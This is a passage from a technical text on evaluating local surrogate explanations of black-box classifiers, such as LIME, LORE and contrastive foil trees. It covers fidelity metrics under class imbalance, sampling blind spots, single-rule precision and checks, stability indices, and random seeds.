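$$E = \frac{\sum_i \pi_x(z_i)\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \pi_x(z_i)}.$$

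In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) score LIME's explanations of neural networks with an R-squared that uses the same weights.

These formulas give very different scores when the foil is rare. Suppose the black box assigns 980 of 1,000 neighbours to the fact class and the other 20 to the foil class. One tree has no splits and always predicts the fact. Another predicts the foil for 15 of the 20 foil points and for 5 of the fact points.

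| | Tree without splits | Tree that finds 15 foil points |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| F1 for the foil | 0 | 0.75 |
| F1 for the fact | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| R-squared, with classes as 0 and 1 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Contrastive rule | none | at least one |

The agreement rates differ by only 0.01, although only one of the trees can be used to answer the user's question. An F1 score of 0.99 is no better evidence unless the paper states which class it refers to. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, mentions separate fidelity scores for each class as an option for imbalanced data.

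Kernel weights can make the problem worse. If the 20 foil points lie further away and each have a weight of 0.1, while the others have a weight of 1, the weighted agreement of the tree without splits rises from 0.98 to 0.998.

R-squared shows that the tree is useless here, but it can be misleading in other neighbourhoods. If the black box's probability of a refusal varies between 0.70 and 0.95 around an applicant, a regression tree may follow it almost perfectly and score close to 1, even though the neighbourhood contains no granted loan. If the probability hardly varies, say between 0.990 and 0.992, R-squared may be near zero although every prediction is within 0.002 of the black box's probability.

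### The points behind the score

Researchers apply these formulas to at least five different sets of points.

| Points | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate's training points | The tree fits the labels it learned from | Whether it has picked up accidents of the sample |
| Fresh points from the same sampler | The tree is right across the sampler's range | Everything the sampler rarely or never reaches |
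| Real held-out cases | The tree is right about typical cases | Whether it is right near the instance |
| Points that one rule covers | That rule leads to the class it names | The tree's other rules |
| The instance itself (the hit) | The tree gives the instance the class of the fact | Every other point |

Measuring fidelity on the tree's own training points overestimates it. A tree grown until every leaf is pure fits those points perfectly, even if their labels are coin flips. Limiting the tree's size reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With 100 coin-flip labels and 1,000 irrelevant yes/no features, a single split on the best-fitting feature typically matches about 67 of the labels, but only half of any new ones.

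LORE's fidelity of 0.993 was measured on training points. When Guidotti and colleagues varied the number of neighbours on the German credit data, the hit rate changed but the fidelity did not. Too few neighbours therefore worsened the prediction for the borrower being explained without lowering the fidelity score.

Scoring on fresh points removes this bias and requires only more queries to the black box. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, scored each surrogate on 50,000 new points, enough to make sampling error in the score negligible. The main concern is then where the points lie.

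The clearest mismatch occurs when a tree is trained near one instance but scored on a whole test set, as in the foil tree's 2018 validation. Suppose a black box grants loans to applicants under 40 if their income is above 30, and to older applicants if their debts are at most 10. For a 25-year-old, a tree that grants loans when income is above 30 is a perfect local surrogate. If half the test cases are older and the tree does no better than chance on them, it scores only 0.75. A tree that is wrong only about the 5% of test cases most like this applicant would score 0.95, even though it is useless for explaining this applicant's result.

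A fidelity score averaged over the whole dataset can hide large differences between parts of the data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network on Californian house prices, using only homes from the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's R-squared was about 0.65 in this range and in the richest tenth, but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. The example illustrates the problem, but we can infer little from it about local trees because the surrogate was global and the task was regression.

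An analyst can test only on real cases near the instance, which fixes the mismatch but may leave very few cases. The German credit test set contains 200 borrowers. Perhaps a handful resemble any given borrower, and possibly none of those have the foil class.

### Scoring a single rule

The user usually sees one or two rules, not the whole tree, so the most relevant score is often a rule's precision, which is the share of the points it covers where the black box predicts the same class as the rule. In the example above, if the second tree has a single foil-leaf, its contrastive rule covers 20 points, and the black box assigns 15 of them to the foil class. The rule's precision is 0.75, while the whole tree agrees with the black box on 99% of points.

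Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define a closely related quantity, sufficiency. If an explanation for one case also applies to a second, randomly chosen case, sufficiency is the probability that the black box gives both the same class. For a decision tree, the average over all cases is

$$m = 1 - \sum_{\text{leaves } \ell} \mu(\ell)\Bigl(1 - \sum_c p_{c,\ell}^2\Bigr),$$

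where $\mu(\ell)$ is the share of cases in leaf $\ell$ and $p_{c,\ell}$ is the share of those cases to which the black box gives class $c$. The foil-leaf in the example has a value of $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. The whole tree has a value of 0.98, because the foil-leaf contains only 2% of the points. Averages over a tree hardly register the leaf that matters most for the contrast.

Dasgupta and colleagues also emphasise that the score depends on which cases occur. An explanation for an animal classifier may safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Similarly, suppose two banks use the same black box to assess loans, and a rule about income holds only for applicants with permanent jobs. The rule's precision is about 0.95 at a bank where 95% of applicants have permanent jobs, and about 0.60 at a bank where 60% do.

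An explanation is disqualified if its tree disagrees with the black box on the instance being explained. Agreement on that instance is only weak evidence of fidelity, because a tree without splits always predicts the majority class and therefore agrees on every instance whose fact is that class.

### Published scores

"Fidelity" can refer to different measures. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses it for the loss at the explained instance itself, so it resembles the hit and lower values are better. The paper uses "instability" for the loss on the instance's nearest neighbours, which other papers would call local fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* lists 34 publications that compare a surrogate's outputs with the black box's. Some of the local methods use real neighbours for this comparison, and others use synthetic ones.

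In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) reviewed dozens of LIME variants and found no established standard for evaluating them. Many papers cover only some of the relevant criteria, and the metrics often favour the improvement the paper claims. Code was missing for about half of the methods, which makes them hard to compare directly, and many papers compare their method only with the original LIME. Knab and colleagues call for a common evaluation framework. For contrastive rules, such a framework would have to score the foil separately, which an overall fidelity measure does not do.

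Some fidelity scores are high by construction. SHAP divides the difference between the model's average output and its prediction among the features, so by design the average plus the features' shares equals the prediction. Nanduri and colleagues measure SHAP's fidelity by checking how well this sum reproduces the prediction. On a power-fault data set with six features, they report a fidelity of 1.00 for a neural network and conclude that the explanations are faithful. But an explanation that assigned the whole difference to one arbitrary feature would also score 1.00, so the score doesn't show whether the individual shares are right.

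### Fresh points with the same blind spot

Testing a tree on fresh points from its own sampler is circular if the sampler never reaches the decision boundary. In the earlier example of a ball in 100 dimensions, only about 4 in 100 million sampled points lie beyond the boundary, in the foil. A tree without splits will almost certainly agree with the black box on all 5,000 training points. It will almost certainly also get a perfect score on 5,000 fresh points, because the chance that they include even one from the foil is about 1 in 5,000.

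If the sampler produces a foil point with probability $q$, it misses the foil in all $n$ draws with probability $(1-q)^n$. When 5,000 points contain no foil, an analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that $q$ is below 0.06%. This bound describes the sampler and doesn't show that the foil is far away, since the boundary in the example is closer to the instance than almost every sampled point.

Knab and colleagues distinguish locality problems, where the sampled points do not represent the nearby decision boundary, from fidelity problems, where the surrogate does not match the black box. They note that poor sampling can also cause poor fidelity. Poor sampling is more deceptive when it produces high fidelity, which can happen because the black box is easy to match on a sample that misses the boundary altogether. The missing rules in the tests by State and colleagues are an example.

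The remedy is to include test points obtained in another way. These could be real cases that the black box classifies as the foil, points found by searching for the decision boundary, or points from the same sampler with a larger spread. A tree without splits misclassifies every foil point among them.

Comparing samplers also requires a shared test set, because a sampler can generate test points that are easy to classify, as LORE_sa's genetic search may have done. It would be fairer to train one tree per sampler and score all the trees on the same points, some near the instance and some near the boundary. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether a tree that does well near the boundary does worse near the instance.

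### How little one leaf can prove

State and colleagues call the share of the majority class in a surrogate's leaf the fidelity at that leaf, meaning the estimated probability that the black box gives the same class there. The estimate can rest on very few points. If the true error rate at a leaf is $e$, then $n$ independent points all agree with the leaf's prediction with probability $(1-e)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

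$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Points at the leaf, all in agreement | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A leaf whose ten sampled points all have the same black-box label shows a confidence of 100%, but the black box could still disagree with the leaf in about a quarter of cases (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit). If one of the ten points has a different label, that limit rises to 39%. When the points have kernel weights, the effective sample size is a better guide to this uncertainty than the number of points.

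The calculation assumes that the points were not used to choose the leaf. Training points violate this assumption because the learner uses them to search for splits that produce pure leaves. Suppose a tree has 20 leaves with ten points each, and the true error rate in every leaf is 26%. On average, one leaf will look pure by chance, and a program that selects pure foil-leaves when it can will pick that one. The test should therefore use new points.

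Test points for a tree's rule are easy to get because the rule states exactly which region it covers. An analyst can generate 300 points inside that region and query the black box for each. The number of points needed for a given confidence is the same with 5 features as with 500, so checking a finished rule does not become harder as the number of features grows, although finding a good one becomes much harder. A list of feature weights may not define a region to test because, as Dasgupta and colleagues point out, it is sometimes unclear where a local linear model is supposed to apply.

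This requires access to the black box. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee (2024) considers people who do not trust the provider of their explanations and who pool the decisions and explanations they receive to look for inconsistencies. Bhattacharjee proves that a successful audit can require a prohibitively large number of queries, particularly in high dimensions, and that the difficulty depends on how local the explanations are. If each explanation covers only a tiny region, two people will rarely receive explanations that apply to the same case, so they will usually have nothing to compare. A refused applicant who receives a single rule can check even less than these auditors can.

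### Checks for a contrastive rule

The quickest check is to change the instance as the rule requires and query the black box once. Many of LORE's counterfactual instances failed this check in 2018, but a few more queries can correct a slightly misplaced threshold. In the earlier example, where the tree's threshold is 900 and the black box's is 930, a query at 901 returns "refuse" and one at 1,000 returns "grant". Halving the interval between them seven times locates the black box's threshold to within one unit, assuming the class changes only once between the two incomes. The corrected rule is better than the tree's, and the user need not know that the tree was wrong.

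The analyst can also undo the changes one at a time, as in the resets after a boundary search. If a rule requires a higher income and a different job, but a higher income alone changes the black box's prediction, the job condition is unnecessary and may come from a chance split in the tree.

A rule can pass the check at one point and still fail elsewhere in its region. In the earlier example of a Virginica flower, the rule "petal width at most 1.75" lacked its lower limit. Suppose the black box switches species at exactly 0.8 and 1.75 cm. The counterfactual instance, with a width of 1.75, is a Versicolor and passes the check. But if an analyst draws widths evenly between 0.1 and 1.75, only about 58% produce a Versicolor, and all the failures lie below 0.8. Sampling inside the region therefore shows that a condition is missing and where it belongs.

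For such a sample, the analyst has to decide how to set the features the rule doesn't mention. If the rule is advice to one applicant, those features should stay at that applicant's values, because the claim is that nothing else needs to change. If a bank wants to use the rule to describe who gets a loan in general, those features should vary as they do among its applicants. A rule that passes the first test but fails the second should come with the restriction "for applicants otherwise like this one".

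A single measure can combine several of these requirements. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020) scores a simple model on three conditions for each case. The model must give the case the same class as the black box, give that class to a reduced version of the case that keeps only what is enough for the black box's decision, and give a different class to a contrastive version. The loss is zero only if all three conditions hold. A tree without splits that predicts the fact meets the first two but fails the third, so it cannot get a perfect score, however rare the foil is.

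### Black boxes with a known rule

All these checks compare a surrogate with a black box whose true rule nobody knows. Researchers can also test the method on problems with a known answer, and *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) provides artificial data sets for this. The distributions of these data sets are known exactly, so researchers can calculate quantities that they could only estimate on real data, and compare the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP with the exact values.

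However, knowing how data were generated does not guarantee knowing what a model learned from them. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers create data with the importance of each feature set in advance, train a black box on them, and compare explanations of the black box with those importances. In one of the paper's examples, the set importances disagree with the decision boundary that a neural network learned. An accurate explanation of that network would get a low score, while an explanation that matched the data but not the network would get a high one. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a low score is due to the explanation method or the network.

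Using a model with a readable rule as the black box avoids this. A simple test for contrastive trees would be to write a function that grants a loan if income is above 30 and debts are at most 10, add 98 features that it ignores, and run the whole procedure on it. For an applicant with an income of 25 and debts of 5, the right answer is "income above 30". If the procedure returns "income above 34 and age below 50", it has found the relevant feature, misplaced the threshold by 4 and added an irrelevant condition. The test should score these errors separately, which the artificial tests of LORE_sa did not do.

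Decision trees fit axis-parallel rules unusually well, so a fair benchmark also needs slanted boundaries and black boxes that depend slightly on each of many features. Success on such a benchmark does not prove that a method will work on a particular neural network. Failure is more informative, because a method that cannot recover a two-feature rule among 100 features, with the sampler and query budget it will have in practice, is unlikely to do better on a real model with as many features.

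### The same outputs for different reasons

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that fidelity measures the wrong thing, because a surrogate that behaves almost identically to the black box "might use completely different features". Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model can predict the scores from race even if COMPAS never uses it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the warning and adds that a developer with a black box and a surrogate has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

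The usual reply is that a surrogate claims only to match outputs. *BELLA* (2023), which presents a local linear explanation method, concedes that nobody can be certain afterwards which features contributed to a prediction, since the model could have produced it at random. If similar cases get similar predictions, one can only infer that the features they share probably played a part. Rudin would accept this more modest claim, but suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

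The objection is strongest when a surrogate learns only from real cases. ProPublica, for example, had defendants' scores but could not query the program that produced them. With query access, an analyst can separate features that normally go together, such as age and years of employment. A black box with a threshold on age and a tree with a threshold on years of employment might agree on 95% of real applicants. If the sampler varies the two features independently, with half the points on each side of each threshold, they agree on only 50%. A high score on such points therefore rules out the kind of substitution that Rudin describes, at least in the region the sampler covers, while a high score on held-out real data does not.

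Two programs can compute the same outputs in different ways. This matters to a developer who wants to repair the black box, but less to an applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it. Whether the statement "with an income above 930 and everything else unchanged, the program returns 'grant'" is true depends only on the program's output, so a query can settle it. It would be wrong to read the statement as a claim about the program's internal reasoning.

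Rudin also argues that a surrogate with 90% agreement gives wrong explanations a tenth of the time, and that users therefore cannot trust any of them. That conclusion follows only if nobody can tell which explanations are wrong. Checking each rule against the black box identifies many of the wrong ones before a user sees them. Her alternative, using an interpretable model from the start, is still preferable where it is as accurate. She cites a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS does.

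High fidelity to the black box also doesn't guarantee accuracy on the actual outcomes. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, a linear surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in a neural network's predictions of medical insurance costs. It explained only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, while the network explained 87% and a linear model trained directly on the data explained 78%. Someone who wanted to know what drives costs would have learned more from the directly trained model.

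### A checking procedure

The following checks suit a single contrastive rule. They take roughly 1,000 queries, compared with about 10,000 for generating one of LORE's neighbourhoods.

1. Before using the method on a real model, run it on a function with a known rule and the same number of features. Compare the features and thresholds it returns with the true ones.
2. Count the foil points in the neighbourhood, and confirm that the tree has a foil-leaf and gives the instance the class of the fact. If there are no foil points, change the sampler instead of drawing more points from it.
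3. Change the instance as the rule requires and query the black box. If the class is still the fact, move further into the foil-leaf and narrow down the true threshold.
4. Undo each change separately, and drop every condition that turns out to be unnecessary.
5. Draw 300 new points that satisfy the revised rule, keeping the other features fixed if the rule is meant for one person. Report the share that the black box assigns to the foil.
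6. Score the tree on several hundred new points from a source that reaches both classes. Report the F1 for the foil and the number of foil points next to the agreement rate.
7. Repeat the whole procedure with a new random sample, since a rule can pass every check and still be only one of several that the method might have returned.

If step 3 never produces the foil, the analyst should withhold the rule and report that the search found no contrast. If step 5 gives a low share, the failed points usually show which condition is missing, and a new tree trained on the points from that step can provide it.

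## Whether a repeated run gives the same explanation

A contrastive rule can be correct even though another random neighbourhood might have produced a different one. It helps to check separately whether a second run on the same instance gives the same explanation, which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos call stability, and whether similar instances get similar explanations, which they call regularity.

If two runs explain the same applicant differently, the difference comes from the explanation procedure, because neither the black box nor the applicant has changed. Explanations for two different applicants may also differ because the black box behaves differently for each. In Amoukou and Brunel's example, the black box switches formulas at $x_6 = 0$. The right explanation therefore changes completely between $x_6 = -0.01$ and $x_6 = 0.01$, and a method that explained both cases in the same way would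 be wrong about one of them.

### A swap at the root

Suppose a bank grants a loan if an applicant's income is above 30 or their savings are above 20. An applicant with an income of 25 and savings of 15 is refused. The sampler draws the two features independently, and on average 50% of its points have an income above 30 and 48% have savings above 20. With unlimited points, the information gain is 0.327 bits for splitting on income first and 0.307 bits for splitting on savings first, so income belongs at the root.

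In a sample of 1,000 points, chance can reverse this order. Income has the higher gain if fewer points have low incomes than have low savings. The expected difference is 20 points with a standard deviation of 22, so savings end up at the root in about 19% of runs. The two possible trees are:

- Income first: grant if income is above 30. Otherwise, grant if savings are above 20.
- Savings first: grant if savings are above 20. Otherwise, grant if income is above 30.

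The two trees give the same class to every applicant except a few close to the thresholds, which shift slightly between samples. But the foil tree method picks the nearest foil leaf, which is always below the second split. The explanation is therefore "savings above 20" when income is at the root and "income above 30" when savings is at the root. About three in ten pairs of runs would give different explanations.

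Both rules describe the bank correctly, so the only fault is that the user sees just one of them. LORE avoids this problem here by returning both rules, because the applicant fails one condition on the path to each "grant" leaf, whichever feature is at the root.

In larger trees, a swap at the top can also change the splits further down. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, point out that a tree varies most at the bottom, where explanations of individual predictions usually come from.

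A rule can also change while every split stays the same. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates variation inside the leaves from variation in the tree's structure. If about half of a leaf's points belong to the foil, changing a few points can turn the leaf from a foil-leaf into an ordinary one, and its contrastive rule disappears.

### Comparing two rules

The simplest measure of stability is the Jaccard index, which Guidotti and colleagues used for LORE. It is the number of features two rules share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

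A second measure compares the regions the rules cover by dividing the share of points that satisfy both rules by the share that satisfy at least one. An analyst can estimate it on any common set of points without querying the black box.

Cosine similarity compares two lists of feature importances, $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}.$$

A feature's importance in a tree is usually the total gain of all splits on it, with each split weighted by the number of points it divides. The table shows the three measures for three pairs of rules. The incomes in the second row are evenly spread between 0 and 2,000. In the third row, the sampler varies age and employment together, so that half the points satisfy each condition and the two conditions agree on 95% of points.

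| Rules from two runs | Shared features | Shared region | Cosine similarity of the trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| savings above 20; income above 30 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| income above 900; income above 1,400 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| age above 30; employed for over 8 years | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Like LORE_sa's stability scores, cosine similarity doesn't detect a change in a split threshold, because feature importances measure how much each feature matters, not where the tree splits it. The score of 0.90 for the bank example is also misleading because both trees use both features, but the applicant is told about only one. The region measure barely changes when one feature replaces another that is correlated with it, so it is best to report it alongside the shared features.

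Measures that compare whole trees have similar gaps. According to *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025), many published distances between trees ignore thresholds, and some treat trees as different when only the order of their splits differs. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes each split in two stages, first by how often each feature is chosen and then by how the threshold varies when that feature is chosen. In the bank example, income would be chosen 81% of the time and savings 19%.

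*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two indices for linear surrogates. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of features that two runs have in common. If two runs each list seven features and share five, their VSI is 71%, while their Jaccard index is 56%. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient and counts how often the intervals from two runs overlap.

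Neither index is easy to interpret on its own. Visani and colleagues tested them on Italian loan data with 20 features, using seven per explanation. Two lists of seven picked at random from those 20 would have an expected VSI of 35%. The intervals that the CSI compares overlap about 99% of the time if coefficients vary between runs as much as the formula predicts, even when the sample is so small that the coefficients are nearly useless. A high CSI therefore does not show that the coefficients are close, though a low one is still a warning.

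### High scores for trees and unstable structures

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured stability as the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs, and regularity as the average similarity between an instance's explanation and those of its two nearest neighbours.

| Data set | Linear model, repeated runs | Tree, repeated runs | Soft tree, repeated runs | Tree, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
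| Breast Cancer | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.873 |
| Iris | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.943 | 0.813 |
| Wine | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.864 |
| Digits | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.512 |
| Covertype | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.931 | 0.926 |
| California Housing | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.864 |
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.794 |
| Ames Housing | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.903 |

The ordinary tree scored at least 0.98 on every data set except Digits. These scores compare importances, so they don't show that the rules or thresholds were stable. Some instances may also have scored far below the average. On Breast Cancer, the tree averaged 0.986, with a reported spread of 0.103. If this is the spread across instances, about one instance in fifty could have had a similarity of only 0.2 while the rest were almost perfect.

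Trees look less stable when they are compared by the features they use. In *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) used ten data sets with 14 to 166 features and trained trees, rule sets and linear models 50 times each on different nine-tenths of the data. They then correlated the sets of features used, a measure that averages about zero when features are chosen at random. Trees were among the least stable models and linear models were the most stable, although trees predicted better. Local trees may be less stable than these, because two runs of a local sampler normally share no points, whereas any two training sets in the study shared about 90% of their cases. However, a local surrogate can learn from far more points, which may make it more stable.

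Newer results also show that trees can make stable predictions even when their splits vary. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) compares ordinary trees with single trees that summarise a random forest. The ordinary trees' choice of features varied much more between training sets, but their predictions were just as stable. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) studies trees trained on very few labels. Better settings reduced the spread of prediction errors by 22% but hardly changed how similar the trees' structures were.

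The same study found that deeper trees are less stable. It recommended measuring how mixed a node is with the Gini index rather than entropy. Entropy's logarithm magnifies small changes in the share of a rare class. This could matter for a foil tree, where the rare class is often the foil.

### Letting a test set the sample size

Sampling more points makes a swap less likely. In the bank example, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 points reduces the share of disagreeing pairs from 30% to less than 0.5%. But an analyst doesn't know in advance how close the competing features are.

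Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, let a statistical test decide. LIME often selects features one at a time, adding the feature that correlates most with what the model has not yet explained. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be these correlations for the best two candidates, and $s^2$ the variance that one sampled point contributes to their difference. S-LIME accepts the better candidate only if

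$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk. The factor of 2 is there because the test concerns a second sample, which has random error of its own. If the test fails with a p-value of $p$, the program starts again with $n' = n\,(z_\alpha/z_p)^2$ points. For example, with a p-value of 0.20, 1,000 points become about 3,800. A gap half as large requires four times as many points, and an exact tie can never pass, so the program needs an upper limit.

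S-LIME helped most when there were many features. For a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs, the top five features from two LIME runs had an average Jaccard index of 0.34. S-LIME raised this to 0.99, using up to 100,000 points instead of LIME's 1,000. On breast cancer data with 30 features, it raised the index only from 0.80 to 0.84, using up to 10,000 points. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) likewise finds that LIME's VSI falls as inputs get longer, clearly for a neural network (correlation −0.66) and weakly for boosted trees (−0.16).

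*Approximation Trees* had already applied such a test to decision trees. At each node, the program estimates the probability that each rival split would score better than the current best one on a new sample, then adds up these probabilities. It generates more points until the sum is small enough or it reaches a limit.

On an artificial problem with five features, the trees agreed with a random forest on about 95% of new points, whether the limit was 10,000 or a million points per node. But 100 repeated runs all produced the same structure only when the limit was a million. On an 88-question depression survey, 86 of 100 runs produced the same structure with 500,000 points per split. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker conclude that many existing tree surrogates may reflect their particular sample more than the model they imitate.

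Those trees were global, and a black box may be simpler near one instance. Still, the 5,000 points typical of local methods look few by comparison, especially if a kernel reduces the effective sample size. LORE_sa combines five neighbourhoods but has no such test of whether the sample was large enough.

### Similar applicants

In the table above, the tree's explanations were always less similar between neighbours than between repeated runs. On Digits, the average similarity was 0.512 between neighbours and 0.961 between repeated runs, so sampling noise can explain only a small part of the difference between neighbours. The rest could come from real changes in the black box or from the tree exaggerating small changes, and the score can't be used to tell which.

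Bouyahia and Kalogeratos prove that the gradient of their soft tree changes continuously with the input. The proof applies to one fixed surrogate, but two applicants normally get separately trained surrogates. In their experiments, the soft tree was less regular than the ordinary tree on three of the eight data sets.

Contradictions between rules are more informative. An Anchor rule gives conditions that are supposed to be sufficient for a prediction. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) generated such rules for many people in three data sets, with four kinds of black box. In all 12 combinations of data set and black box, some rules covered the same cases but predicted different classes. Where two rules conflict, at least one must be wrong, and querying the black box on those cases shows which. The same check would work for rules from two local trees, as long as the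 rules include every condition on their paths.

### Stable and wrong

A surrogate that always predicts "refuse" gives the same explanation on every run and for every applicant, but it has no contrastive rule. The Jaccard index of two empty rules is 0/0, which some software may count as perfect agreement, so a stability score should come with the number of runs that produced no rule.

In a less extreme case, the ordinary tree's importances on Wine hardly changed between runs, although its R-squared was only 0.395. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that their indices measure only whether runs agree, and that the explanations may still match the model poorly.

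Some ways of increasing stability, such as widening the kernel, can reduce fidelity near the instance. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore looks for a width that balances stability against fidelity. S-LIME does not adjust the width, so if the kernel is too wide, repeated runs will give the same explanation of too large a region.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos defend the soft tree's lower stability by arguing that more variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. This helps only if someone runs the method several times and compares the results with the black box, since a single run may not return the most faithful one.

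### Fixing the random seed

A random seed is the number from which a program generates all its random draws. With a fixed seed, the sampler produces the same neighbourhood each time and the learner trains the same tree. A bank can then reproduce an explanation it gave months earlier if it has kept the same black box and software.

Even with a fixed seed, the explanation still depends on the random sample. In the bank example, one seed always gives "savings above 20" and another always gives "income above 30", and a user who sees only one seed's output doesn't learn that the other rule exists. A lender that would rather tell applicants about income than savings could also try several seeds and keep one that gives the income rule. With 20 seeds, it has a 98% chance of finding one.

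Measuring stability requires runs with different random seeds. If 20 runs all give the same rule, a different rule could still appear in up to 14% of runs, at 95% confidence. If the runs disagree, the analyst can test each rule on the black box, and the user should see all the rules that pass as alternative explanations.

When comparing two similar applicants, it helps to use the same random seed for both. A sampler that adds noise to the instance then adds the same noise to each applicant, which removes much of the random difference between the neighbourhoods. Any difference between their explanations is then more likely to reflect how the black box treats the two people.
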